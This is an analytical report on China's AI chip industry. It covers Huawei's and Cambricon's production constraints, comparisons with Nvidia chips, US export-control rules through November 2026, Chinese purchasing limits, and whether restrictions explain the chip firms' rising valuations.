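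In 2026, however, HBM is the tightest limit on chip production. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million foreign HBM stacks before US restrictions on it took effect in December 2024. The stockpile was enough for 1 to 2 million Ascend chips, and Epoch AI expects it to run out in 2026. China's leading memory maker, CXMT, has only begun to mass-produce HBM. It devoted 5,000 wafers a month to HBM at the end of 2025, and the research firm SemiAnalysis expects that to reach 30,000 by the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028.

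Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's production in 2026 shows how much the company has to improvise. Of 1.5 million chips:

- 750,000 are Ascend 950PRs, which use a slower and more plentiful kind of memory instead of HBM.
- 430,000 are older Ascend 910Cs with stockpiled or smuggled foreign HBM.
- 240,000 are Ascend 950DTs with Chinese HBM.
- 80,000 are Ascend 950DTs with smuggled HBM.

The total matches what the Wall Street Journal reported Huawei expected. But IDC counted only 572,000 Huawei chips shipped in China in the first half, so Huawei would have to ship over 60% more in the second half than in the first to reach that total.

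The other designers have much less Chinese HBM to share. Epoch AI assumes that in 2026 Huawei takes 75% of CXMT's output and everything from XMC, a memory maker about a tenth of CXMT's size. The remaining 25% of CXMT's output would then supply only about 70,000 chips with as much memory as Huawei's 950DT. Cambricon, Biren, Baidu, Alibaba and others would have to share this memory, though Cambricon alone shipped at least 90,000 chips in six months.

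Cambricon must therefore be drawing on stockpiles, imports or other types of memory, unless Epoch AI's assumption is badly wrong. This may help explain the chip firms' large inventories and advance payments to suppliers, since a company that expects to lose its supply of foreign memory has good reason to buy all it can, even if that uses up most of its cash.

Packaging will matter more as chips get bigger. Huawei plans to quadruple the performance of its chips between the Ascend 950 and the Ascend 970, which is due in late 2028. SMIC's next process will increase transistor density by only about 20%, so most of the gain has to come from larger dies and more dies in each package. A package with more parts has more ways to fail, and a failure wastes all the good dies and memory in the package.

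Morgan Stanley expects both bottlenecks, advanced foundry capacity and the supply of Chinese HBM, to ease somewhat from 2027. It forecasts that China will make 68% of its own AI chips in 2027 and 95% in 2030. Nvidia would still produce far more computing power worldwide. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's 2026 chip output will have less than 4% of the computing power of Nvidia's.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* gives an even larger gap and argues that Huawei would still produce less than half as much as Nvidia if it increased its output a hundredfold by 2027. Epoch AI's figures support a gap of that size only for chips with Chinese HBM, where Nvidia's lead in 2026 is nearly 200-fold. The gap is about 25-fold when chips with foreign or slower memory are included.

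### Huawei's chips compared with Nvidia's

A common unit for comparing AI chips is the H100-equivalent, based on an Nvidia chip that went on sale in 2022. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* calculates a chip's value in H100-equivalents by dividing its top speed in 8-bit arithmetic by the H100's. Storing each number in fewer bits makes calculations faster but less precise. The table uses makers' specifications compiled by Epoch AI and by Cottier and Bye (2026) in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*.

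| | Ascend 910C | Ascend 950DT | Nvidia B300 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Computing rate (H100-equivalents) | 0.76 | about 0.5 | about 2.5 |
| Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | 3.2 | 4 | 8 |
| Link to other chips (terabytes per second) | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.9 |

By this measure, Huawei's new chip is slower than the one it replaces because its dies are smaller. The Ascend 950 is better at 4-bit arithmetic, which developers increasingly use to run finished models. It can do 2 quadrillion 4-bit operations per second, but Nvidia's B300 can do 13.5 quadrillion, nearly seven times as many. Nvidia's lead in 8-bit arithmetic is about fivefold.

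The gap in memory bandwidth is only twofold, and for some work bandwidth matters more than calculating speed. A language model first processes the whole question at once, a stage called prefill, and then writes the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, which is called decoding. For each new token, the chip has to read the model's numbers from memory again. If it reads 20 gigabytes each time, a bandwidth of 4 terabytes per second allows at most 200 tokens per second for a single user, however fast the chip calculates. At 1.6 terabytes per second, the limit is 80.

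Huawei has split the Ascend 950 into two versions for this reason. The 950PR is meant for prefill and has 128 gigabytes of slower memory, with a bandwidth of 1.6 terabytes per second. The 950DT is better at decoding and has 144 gigabytes of HBM. Using slower memory for prefill saves scarce HBM for decoding, which needs it most.

The gap is even smaller per dollar. Epoch AI assumes that a 950DT costs around $20,000, half as much as a B300. At those prices, the B300 provides 3.4 times as much 4-bit computing per dollar, but the two chips are equal in memory bandwidth per dollar. This comparison is rough because the price of the 950DT is a guess.

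Huawei makes up for weaker chips partly by linking more of them. Nvidia's standard system connects 72 GPUs in one rack, while Huawei's new Atlas 950 SuperPoD connects up to 8,192 chips. On paper, the Huawei system has the computing power of about 4,100 H100s and the Nvidia rack that of 180. But all 72 Nvidia GPUs can exchange data at full speed at the same time. In Huawei's system, data between distant chips passes through shared connections that can become congested. Huawei's figure of 1 terabyte per second is the rate at which a chip can send data into the network, and the data may arrive more slowly. Huawei has not published measurements that would show how well the whole system works.

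Cambricon, Moore Threads and MetaX almost certainly sell less powerful chips on average than Huawei's newest. Their revenue per chip is indirect evidence of this. Cambricon earned about $9,000 per accelerator in the first half of 2026. Moore Threads earned about $3,500 to $5,000, and MetaX roughly $3,600 in 2025. These averages depend on IDC's unit estimates and include cheap models as well as flagships, but buyers are short of computing power and would presumably pay more for chips that could replace a B300. Cambricon's much higher revenue per chip also fits its position ahead of Moore Threads and MetaX in Hurun's ranking.

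The smaller companies have no obvious way around the limits that Huawei faces. Any designer that uses SMIC gets about half the transistor density of TSMC's newer process. A clever design can make up for some of that, especially if it targets one kind of model, but probably not a factor of five.

### Software and the models that run on Chinese chips

A chip rarely reaches its top speed in practice. How close it gets depends mainly on software, which divides the work among thousands of processing units and keeps them supplied with data. Nvidia's software platform, CUDA, has tools and ready-made code built up over years, and most AI researchers learned to program on it. Code written for CUDA does not run directly on an Ascend or Cambricon chip. A developer who switches has to rewrite or convert parts of the code, then find out why it is slow or gives wrong results.

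Huawei's equivalent, CANN, came out in 2018 and is still much less mature. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as poorly documented, unstable and buggy, and predicts that Chinese developers will prefer Western chips for training for at least the next few years. DeepSeek had this problem when it tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips. Even with help from Huawei engineers, it could not complete a training run and went back to Nvidia chips.

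Liao Heng, chief scientist of Huawei's chip design arm HiSilicon, says the barrier has since fallen a lot. Code written in new programming languages can be compiled for several kinds of chip, and Liao says leading AI laboratories care less about CUDA than they did two years ago, 东方财富网 reports. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but DeepSeek's recent work supports his claim, at least for running models.

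On 1 December 2026, DeepSeek published the code it uses to run its V4.1 Flash model on Huawei's Ascend 950DT, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). The company already serves a large number of users this way. 凤凰网's *DeepSeek开源昇腾推理代码* (2026) reports that with inputs averaging 98,440 tokens, about the length of a novel, the typical wait for the first token of an answer was 277 milliseconds. The model then produced 137.9 tokens per second for each user, much faster than anyone can read.

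These results are more informative than Huawei's specifications because they come from a customer's live service. DeepSeek reports that each card can process 929,600 input tokens per second, but 97.2% of those tokens were already in a cache. A cache stores earlier results that the system can reuse, for instance when a user continues a long conversation. Each card computed the remaining 26,000 or so tokens per second, which is still fast.

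The results show that the Ascend is good enough for a popular commercial service, but DeepSeek did not publish figures for the same model on Nvidia chips alongside them, so they cannot be used to work out how much slower or more expensive the Ascend is. DeepSeek estimates that each card brings in about 118 yuan an hour at off-peak prices. If a 950DT costs $20,000, it would earn back its price in about seven weeks of continuous use, before the cost of electricity, buildings and staff.

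TrendForce reports that Cambricon has adapted its chips to run the main Chinese open-source models, including DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen, Moonshot AI's Kimi, Zhipu's GLM and MiniMax. Customers can therefore buy Cambricon chips without converting the models themselves. This compatibility also makes it easier for them to switch between Chinese suppliers, so it gives Cambricon little protection from Huawei.

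Training a large model is harder than running one because thousands of chips have to work in step for weeks, and an error in one can stall or spoil the run. In July, Nvidia was still ahead for training the most advanced models, according to *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026). Chinese chips are beginning to power training runs too, according to Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape*. The largest known example is from Meituan, a Chinese food delivery company, which says it trained a model with one trillion parameters (adjustable numbers) on 50,000 Chinese accelerators. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* leaves open whether this is technically plausible.

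If Meituan's account is right, Chinese hardware can train a very large model, though perhaps at a higher cost than Nvidia's. Training on this hardware should also improve the software, because developers who push a chip to its limits find faults, and Huawei can then fix them or change the next design. Nvidia gained much of its advantage from the same process. Chinese laboratories now have a strong reason to take part, since they cannot get all the Nvidia chips they want.

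### Huawei's data centre at Horinger

Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of China's largest AI data centres. Cottier and Bye estimated in November 2026 that it has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

Cottier and Bye worked from satellite images. A computer turns nearly all the electricity it uses into heat, so the number and size of the cooling units on a roof show how much power the machines inside can draw. The researchers found four buildings with enough cooling for AI chips. Three appeared to be operating, because some cooling fans were blurred by movement and water vapour was rising from at least one building. The researchers then used Huawei's chip sales over time to work out which chips were probably inside.

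The result was about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older 910Bs, equivalent to 81,000 H100s (90% range 36,000 to 141,000). Even the top of that range would be about an eighth of Colossus 2's computing capacity. Two other Chinese sites, one of them also Huawei's, may be as large as Horinger or slightly larger, so the gap is not explained by choosing an unusually small one.

Horinger probably contains nearly as many AI chips as Cambricon sold in all of 2025. Like China's other existing data centres, it depends on parts that Huawei can no longer easily buy, because the 910C uses foreign HBM and, in many cases, logic dies from TSMC.

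The next buildings will add capacity fairly slowly. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the fourth will open in late December 2026, bringing the site to the equivalent of 104,000 H100s. A fifth, with Ascend 950 chips, should follow in early 2028 and raise the total to 141,000, still about an eighth of Colossus 2's current capacity.

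## US export rules and China's own purchasing rules

When Hurun valued the companies on 9 January 2026, US rules barred Nvidia from selling its best chips in China. Chinese officials were also discouraging companies from buying the H20, a weaker chip that Washington had agreed to license. Both governments' policies therefore protected Chinese chip designers from competition with Nvidia.

US export rules are much easier to check than China's purchasing rules. The Bureau of Industry and Security publishes most of its rules in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, with definitions exact enough to determine whether a chip is covered. Most of the Chinese limits became public only through news stories that cite unnamed people, so their wording, dates and exceptions are less certain.

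### The chip rules of 2022 and 2023

BIS issued its first broad controls on AI chips on 7 October 2022. They required a licence to send China any chip that both calculated above a certain speed and exchanged data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia's A100 met both conditions. Nvidia then designed two versions for China, the A800 and H800, which did AI calculations as fast as the originals but had slower links to other chips, so they needed no licence.

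*Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), closed that gap when it took effect on 17 November 2023. It dropped link speed as a condition and based the controls on chips' computing power and their computing power per unit of area. BIS reviews license applications for China under a "presumption of denial", meaning it refuses them unless the applicant makes an unusually good case.

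The 2023 rule also applies to Chinese companies' operations abroad. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* describes a worldwide licence requirement for any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. ByteDance's Singapore subsidiary needs a licence, just as its Beijing head office does.

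BIS gave military modernisation and surveillance as its reasons for the controls. In comments on the 2022 rule, a member of Congress passed on a constituent's warning that foreign products, including Chinese ones, would replace American ones. BIS replied that it shared concerns about controls that disadvantaged American products, and that it intended to keep its controls as focused as its security aims allowed.

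### How the rules measure a chip

The main measure is total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak speed in trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second. The formula multiplies this by 2 because manufacturers count each step as two operations, a multiplication and an addition. A datasheet speed in trillions of operations per second already counts both, so it is multiplied only by the number of bits in each number.

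Multiplying by the bit length makes speeds at different precisions comparable. A chip can often do twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers. In the rule's example, 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and 300 trillion at 16 bits both give a TPP of 4,800. If a chip's TPP differs between bit lengths, the highest value counts.

A second measure, performance density, is the TPP divided by the area of the chip's logic dies in square millimetres. Without it, a buyer could replace one restricted chip with several smaller ones that each fall below the limit. A data-centre chip comes under the 2023 rule if it meets any of these conditions:

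- a TPP of at least 4,800
- a TPP of at least 2,400 and a performance density of at least 1.6
- a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 3.2

Some chips that meet only the second or third condition can qualify for an exception, under which the exporter notifies BIS in advance instead of applying for a licence.

The next table applies the formula to four Nvidia chips, using Nvidia's published specifications and, for the B300, Epoch AI's speed figure.

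| | H100 | H20 | H200 | B300 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Speed (trillion operations per second) | 1,979 | 296 | 1,979 | about 13,500 |
| Bit length | 8 | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| TPP | 15,832 | 2,368 | 15,832 | about 54,000 |
| Memory bandwidth (gigabytes per second) | 3,350 | 4,000 | 4,800 | 8,000 |
| Controlled by the 2023 rule | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

The H100's TPP is more than three times the 4,800 limit. (Nvidia also advertises a speed twice as high for it, which relies on skipping zeros in the data, but the formula ignores such shortcuts.)

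The H20's TPP of 2,368 is below the 2,400 in the second condition. It exceeds the 1,600 in the third, but that condition also requires a density of at least 3.2. The H20 uses the same die design as the H100, with an area of about 814 square millimetres, which gives it a density of 2.9. It therefore met none of the three conditions. Nvidia almost certainly chose the H20's speed to fit the rule, since a chip 2% faster would have met the second condition.

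The formula leaves out memory bandwidth, which often limits how fast a language model can generate text, and the H20 has more of it than the H100. That made the H20 a good chip for running large models, even though its calculation speed, only 15% of the H100's, made it a poor one for training them. For a single user, it could generate an answer about a fifth faster than the H100.

### Entity List entries and foundry checks

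The chip rules restrict what Chinese companies can buy, while other US rules restrict what Chinese chip designers can have manufactured. BIS added Cambricon to the Entity List in December 2022, and Moore Threads and Biren in October 2023, on the day it announced the revised chip rule. Neither batch included MetaX.

A supplier needs a licence to send US technology to a company on the list. For these three designers, BIS extended the requirement to many goods made abroad with American tools or software. TSMC uses such tools, so it needs a licence to make chips for them. The listings don't stop the companies from selling to Chinese customers, including those who can no longer buy from Nvidia.

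US chip rules also cover chips that foreign foundries make with American technology, so even a Chinese designer outside the Entity List cannot freely order a powerful data-centre chip from TSMC. Huawei's Ascend 950 has a total processing performance (TPP) of about 8,000, based on its 4-bit speed, and would be well over the rules' limit.

These rules work only if the foundry knows what it is making and for whom. In 2024, evidence emerged that dies TSMC had made for another customer had ended up in Huawei's Ascend chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), published on 16 January, made foundries and packaging companies responsible for more of the checking.

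Under this rule, a foundry must presume that any advanced logic chip is a restricted data-centre chip unless it has specific grounds to think otherwise, such as BIS having approved the designer or the designer counting as "authorized". According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, an authorized designer must give the foundry information about itself and its customers, which the foundry passes on to BIS.

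A foundry can also overcome the presumption if it packages the chip outside China and the finished product has fewer than 30 billion transistors. A chip below that limit is probably too small to be a leading AI processor, since the H100 has 80 billion. For chips without high-bandwidth memory, the limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures*. A similar test applies if an approved packaging company packages the chip.

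The foundry rule's status became unclear within months. In the same week of January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had also published its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences to export advanced chips almost anywhere in the world. In May, under the new Trump administration, BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. The chairman of the House Select Committee on China later wrote to BIS that this had also made it unclear whether TSMC could send unpackaged dies to unapproved designers outside China without the foundry checks. He blamed such exports for part of Huawei's supply.

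The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) also gave designers until 31 December 2026, instead of April, to apply for approval.

### The H20 licence requirement and its reversal

Nvidia could sell the H20 in China without a licence until April 2025, when the US government sent it a letter requiring one. Nvidia disclosed the letter to its investors. The requirement covered the H20 and any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth or link speed, so the government evidently thought the published formula missed something important. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge, mainly for H20 stock it could no longer sell.

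The US government reversed its position within three months. In July, Nvidia announced that officials had assured it of licences to sell the H20 in China, and in August President Trump confirmed that the government would receive 15% of the revenue from those sales.

By then, Chinese officials were discouraging buyers. Nvidia sold only about $50 million of H20 chips in the quarter to October 2025, out of total revenue of $57 billion. Sales would almost certainly have been much higher if US licences had been the only obstacle, since Chinese companies had bought billions of dollars' worth of the chip before April.

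### China's limits on foreign chips

China made its first open move on 31 July 2025, when its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, announced that it had summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20 chip. Nvidia denied that its chips had any "backdoor" that would let an outsider control them. The announcement did not ban the H20, but it served as a warning to any company considering an order.

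The press then reported two stricter instructions, neither of which the government published. In August, Bloomberg reported that officials had urged companies to avoid the H20, particularly for government work. In September, the Financial Times reported that the regulator had told large technology companies to stop buying the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip made for China.

Reuters reported a more formal limit in November 2025. New data centres with state funding were to use only Chinese AI chips, and projects less than 30% complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them. This report also relied on unnamed sources. If it is accurate, these projects must use Chinese chips even if Washington allows exports. The limit does not directly bind ByteDance or Alibaba when they build with their own money, which may be why Beijing has used import approvals to control their purchases.

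Chinese targets for domestic chips are easier to document because local governments publish them. A 2024 Shanghai plan called for Chinese chips to make up more than half of those in the city's new AI computing centres by 2025. Beijing's city plan for 2024 to 2027 aims for AI computing infrastructure built entirely from Chinese-controlled hardware and software by 2027. It also offers companies that buy domestic GPUs a subsidy based on how much they invest. Cities that miss their targets face no obvious penalty.

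The central government supports the chip industry mainly with money. In May 2024 it set up the third phase of its national semiconductor fund, with registered capital of 344 billion yuan, or about $48 billion. The fund invests in the whole industry, including the factories and equipment makers that chip designers depend on. The Financial Times reported in late 2025 that some local governments had cut electricity bills by up to half for data centres that used Chinese chips. The cuts offset a disadvantage of these chips, which are less efficient and need more electricity for the same work.

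Much of this support reaches chip designers indirectly, through better factories or customers who can afford to buy more. Cambricon, for example, would record a subsidised order from a city computing centre as ordinary revenue, not as a subsidy.

### The H200 decision

On 8 December 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China in return for a 25% payment to the US government, according to JD Supra, a website that republishes law firms' notes. The H200 has nearly seven times the total processing performance of the H20 and 20% more memory bandwidth. The announcement came a month before Hurun's valuation date, but the rule implementing it took effect on 15 January 2026, six days after the valuation date.

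The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Exporters still need a licence, which BIS can refuse. The H200 and AMD's comparable MI325X fall within both limits. The B300 exceeds both, and its TPP is more than two and a half times the limit. The bandwidth limit also fills a gap that the H20 had exposed in the TPP formula, which does not count memory bandwidth.

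To qualify for the new review, an exporter has to show that:

- sales to China will not delay orders from US customers or take foundry capacity from chips meant for them
- China and Macau will receive no more than half as much of the product, measured by total TPP, as US customers have
- the chips are not for military use, and the buyer will control who uses them remotely
- an independent laboratory has checked each shipment in the United States

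The laboratory may test a sample from each batch. If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s to US customers, it could send up to 500,000 to China.

Testing in the United States brings chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan through US customs. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that a tariff on semiconductors with the same performance thresholds took effect in parallel. The government can therefore collect its 25% as an import duty. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which is probably why the government did not charge Nvidia on the sale to China.

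The rule is stricter on Chinese companies' data centres abroad than on those in China. Case-by-case review applies only to exports from the United States to users in China or Macau, so an application to send an H200 to ByteDance in Malaysia still faces a presumption of denial. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) guidance *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on 31 May, confirmed that the 2023 licence requirement for overseas branches of Chinese companies was still in force. Some exporters had wondered whether it had lapsed when BIS stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule. The guidance allowed genuine data-centre operators to keep using chips they already had.

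### H200 sales in 2026

In January 2026, days before Hurun published its list, Reuters reported that Chinese customs officials had told their agents that H200 chips were not permitted to enter the country. The government did not announce a ban.

It loosened this block over the summer. By mid-August the first chips had reached ByteDance and Tencent, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*, but most licensed chips had to stay in Hong Kong, which lacked the electricity to run them. US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so a chip stored there has already cleared those rules.

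In early November, about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing was withholding approval for large-scale imports. The number comes from two unnamed people in a Reuters story published by AsiaOne, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). If it is right, the chips would have about 70% of the computing power of all the AI chips Huawei is expected to produce in 2026, measured in H100 equivalents and based on Epoch AI's estimates for Huawei.

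The stock in Hong Kong is probably large, but Nvidia's accounts give some reason to think that 600,000 chips is too high. The company sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of the H200's generation to China in the quarter to 25 October, according to another Reuters story, AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). For 600,000 chips, that would be only $4,000 each. At a more realistic $20,000 each, the quarter's sales would be 120,000 chips. Nvidia may have sold others earlier in the year, but its executives had described H200 sales to China as less than 1% of data-centre revenue. The stock could also include chips for which Nvidia has not yet recorded a sale.

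Deliveries to the mainland were much smaller. Washington had approved sales to ten Chinese companies, and several large internet companies had received about 10,000 H200 chips each. If all ten had received that many, the total would be about 100,000, roughly the number of chips Cambricon shipped in the first half of 2026, though the H200 is almost certainly much more powerful than the average Cambricon chip.

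On 17 November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors that the company was no longer shipping licensed H200-generation chips to China. Kress gave no reason and did not rule out starting again. Betz (2026) reports in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* that Nvidia had left Chinese data-centre revenue out of its forecast for the next quarter. Beijing's refusal to let the chips in most likely explains the halt, because American licences were in place and a large stock was already in Hong Kong.

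### The rule of November 2026

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could legally avoid most of these limits by renting Nvidia chips in another country, for example by training a model in Malaysia on chips it could not have imported. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this gap to a 2009 advisory opinion, which BIS reaffirmed in 2014. BIS reasoned that selling computing time over a network exports neither the machine nor its technology.

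The House had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), an Associated Press story. The case of Megaspeed added to the pressure for such controls. The Singapore company provides computing power to Chinese customers from data centres in Southeast Asia, and US officials suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent accused the Commerce Department of acting too late against the company.

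The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) acknowledges that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the new rule. They may have done so because of that dispute. The rule took effect on 19 November. BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027 and may still revise it.

The rule's main provision requires a licence to supply advanced chips if the supplier knows they will go into a data centre that provides Chinese companies with more than 12 million TPP in total. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that this provision applies anywhere in the world. Linked data centres count together towards the threshold, so an operator can't stay below it by dividing a customer's work among them. A licence may become necessary later if a data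 centre built for other customers begins to serve Chinese ones.

The threshold of 12 million TPP equals about 760 H100s or 220 B300s, and that many B300s would fill about three of Nvidia's standard racks. Developers train leading models on tens of thousands of chips, so the threshold is high enough for small projects but too low to train a competitive large model.

Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Recommendation systems for online shops and social media are exempt, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). The exemption is valuable to ByteDance, whose apps depend on recommending videos, but it does not cover the company's language models.

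The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the customer is. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the rule's text, which refers to a "higher-than-normal risk" that chips sent to these countries will end up elsewhere. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter files regular reports. An American cloud company can therefore keep expanding in Malaysia, but it has to watch how much computing power it sells to Chinese customers.

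A third part of the rule narrows the ways a foundry or packaging company can overcome the presumption that an advanced chip is restricted, depending on where the designer or its parent company is based. This should make it harder to order chips for a Chinese company through a little-known firm in Southeast Asia. The rule also formally repeals most of the Diffusion Rule but keeps the foundry checks, which settles the doubt that the House committee's chairman had raised.

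The rule will be difficult to enforce because a data centre has to know who ultimately owns its customers, and a Chinese company can rent through an intermediary. Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's claims about the legality of earlier remote-access arrangements "contestable". Even so, the rule closes the largest legal route for Chinese developers to use Nvidia's newest chips.

### Changes in Nvidia's access to China

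The table lists the main steps in date order and whether each narrowed or widened Chinese companies' access to Nvidia's data-centre chips. Before Hurun's valuation date, the US government had begun to loosen its limits while China was tightening its own. On that date, US rules still blocked sales to China of the H200 and anything better, and the main obstacle to buying the H20 was pressure from the Chinese government.

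| Date | Government | Action | Access | Main record |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October 2022 | US | First AI chip rule | Narrowed | Published rule |
| November 2023 | US | Computing-power limits that also cover the A800 and H800 | Narrowed | Published rule |
| April 2025 | US | Licence requirement for the H20 | Narrowed | Letter that Nvidia disclosed |
| July–August 2025 | US | Promise of H20 licences | Widened | Company and presidential statements |
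| July–September 2025 | China | H20 security inquiry and pressure on buyers | Narrowed | Official notice of the inquiry, press reports of the rest |
| November 2025 | China | Domestic chips only in new state-funded data centres | Narrowed | Press report |
| 8 December 2025 | US | Decision to allow H200 sales | Widened, but not yet in force | Presidential announcement |
| **9 January 2026** | | **Hurun's valuation date** | | |
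| 15 January 2026 | US | Case-by-case review for the H200 | Widened | Published rule |
| January 2026 | China | H200 stopped at customs | Narrowed | Press report |
| By August 2026 | China | First H200 deliveries allowed | Widened slightly | Press report |
| Early November 2026 | China | Approval for large-scale H200 imports withheld | Kept narrow | Press report |
| 19 November 2026 | US | Limits on remote access and on exports to five more countries | Narrowed | Published rule |

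## Did export restrictions cause the rise?

US export restrictions very probably helped Cambricon and its Chinese rivals win customers from Nvidia, but they are a weaker explanation for the jump in the companies' values between the January 2025 and January 2026 lists. The main restrictions dated from 2022 and 2023, and the US government was loosening some of them by the time Hurun valued the companies. Chinese purchasing policy, the worldwide boom in AI spending and a burst of stock-market listings raised values in the same period.

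### Hurun's claim

News reports disagree about how far Rupert Hoogewerf, Hurun's chairman, attributed the chip firms' prominence to tighter US restrictions. Xinhua says he attributed it "partly" to them, and Cheng repeats Xinhua's sentence almost word for word. In a longer quotation, which China Speakers Bureau takes from the news service of the brokerage Futu, he calls the restrictions "the core reason". gmt8press' *Top 50 AI enterprises nationwide, Beijing accounts for 40%, Cambricon ranks first* (2026) attributes the same phrase to the list's organisers.

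"Core reason" is probably closer to what Hurun published in Chinese. The phrase is odd in English but literally translates a common Chinese one, 核心原因, and the rest of the sentence is nearly the same in both reports that contain it. Xinhua seems to have softened the wording. This changes the meaning only modestly, since a core reason can still be one of several. Digitimes reports that Hurun also expects domestic demand, policy support and a developing local industry to raise the chip firms' profile over the next five years.

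In the longer quotation, Hoogewerf was specifically explaining why the number of chip companies rose from five to 14 and why the top three all make AI chips. He said the US restrictions had forced China to develop its own computing power faster. On this account, part of the effect comes from China's response, so Chinese subsidies and purchasing rules could be a result of the restrictions rather than a separate cause. He also mentioned that four chip companies had gone public in two months.

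Cambricon already ranked first on the previous year's list, when the US chip rules were more than two years old. In the remarks Laoyaoba quotes about that list, Hoogewerf credits Cambricon's research and does not mention export restrictions. If the restrictions explain the change between the two lists, they or their effects must have changed in 2025. The restrictions may have taken time to work.

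### Possible causes

Other observers usually name several causes. The day after Hurun released its ranking, a Chinese expert in Global Times' *Chinese chip firms release strong profit forecasts for 2025* (2026) attributed the growth of China's chip industry to demand, policy support and the room in the market that US restrictions had created. The table lists the main possible causes and the evidence we would expect to see if each were important.

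| Possible cause | What one would expect |
| --- | --- |
| US rules divert demand from Nvidia | Data-centre chip designers gain more than other AI companies, mostly after Washington tightens its rules |
| Chinese purchasing limits and subsidies | Gains continue when Washington loosens its rules |
| Worldwide growth in AI spending | AI companies gain whether or not the US rules protect them |
| Stock-market listings | Newly listed companies gain most, whatever they sell |
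| US limits on foundries and memory | Sales grow more slowly than orders, which holds values down |

The limits on foundries and memory work against the other four. Chinese designers gained customers but could not fully supply them after losing access to TSMC and foreign high-bandwidth memory. A measured effect of "export restrictions" is therefore the net result of increased demand and reduced supply.

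A rough calculation shows how much demand the restrictions could have diverted to Chinese chipmakers. Jensen Huang puts Nvidia's share of the Chinese market before the restrictions at about 95%. If Nvidia had kept that share of the roughly 4 million accelerators sold in China in 2025, all its competitors together would have sold about 200,000. Chinese suppliers actually sold 1.65 million, of which Cambricon sold 116,000. With the same proportion of the 200,000, Cambricon would have sold about 14,000 chips, and its revenue would have been around 0.8 billion yuan instead of 6.5 billion. At its January price-to-sales ratio of 97, it would have been worth some 76 billion yuan, barely enough for the top ten.

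This is an upper estimate of the US rules' effect. Chinese chips have improved since 2022, so Nvidia would have lost some of its share anyway, and Chinese officials kept some Nvidia chips out. Huang also opposes the restrictions, which gives him a reason to quote a high starting figure. But even if the true effect was half as large, Cambricon's sales would have been far lower without restrictions from either country.

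Deloitte put global AI chip sales at over $57 billion in 2024 and forecast more than $150 billion for 2025, according to Huanqiu. If Cambricon had grown at that rate, its revenue would have risen from 1.17 billion yuan in 2024 to about 3.1 billion in 2025. It reached 6.5 billion, an increase of 453% according to Cambricon's *2025年年度报告* (2026). The worldwide boom could therefore account for a bit more than half of the growth, measured on a logarithmic scale.

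The estimates for diverted demand and worldwide spending measure different things. The restrictions can explain most of the level of Cambricon's sales, because without them Nvidia might still dominate the market, but much less of the growth in one particular year. Hoogewerf's statement was about the change since the previous list, so growth is the more relevant measure.

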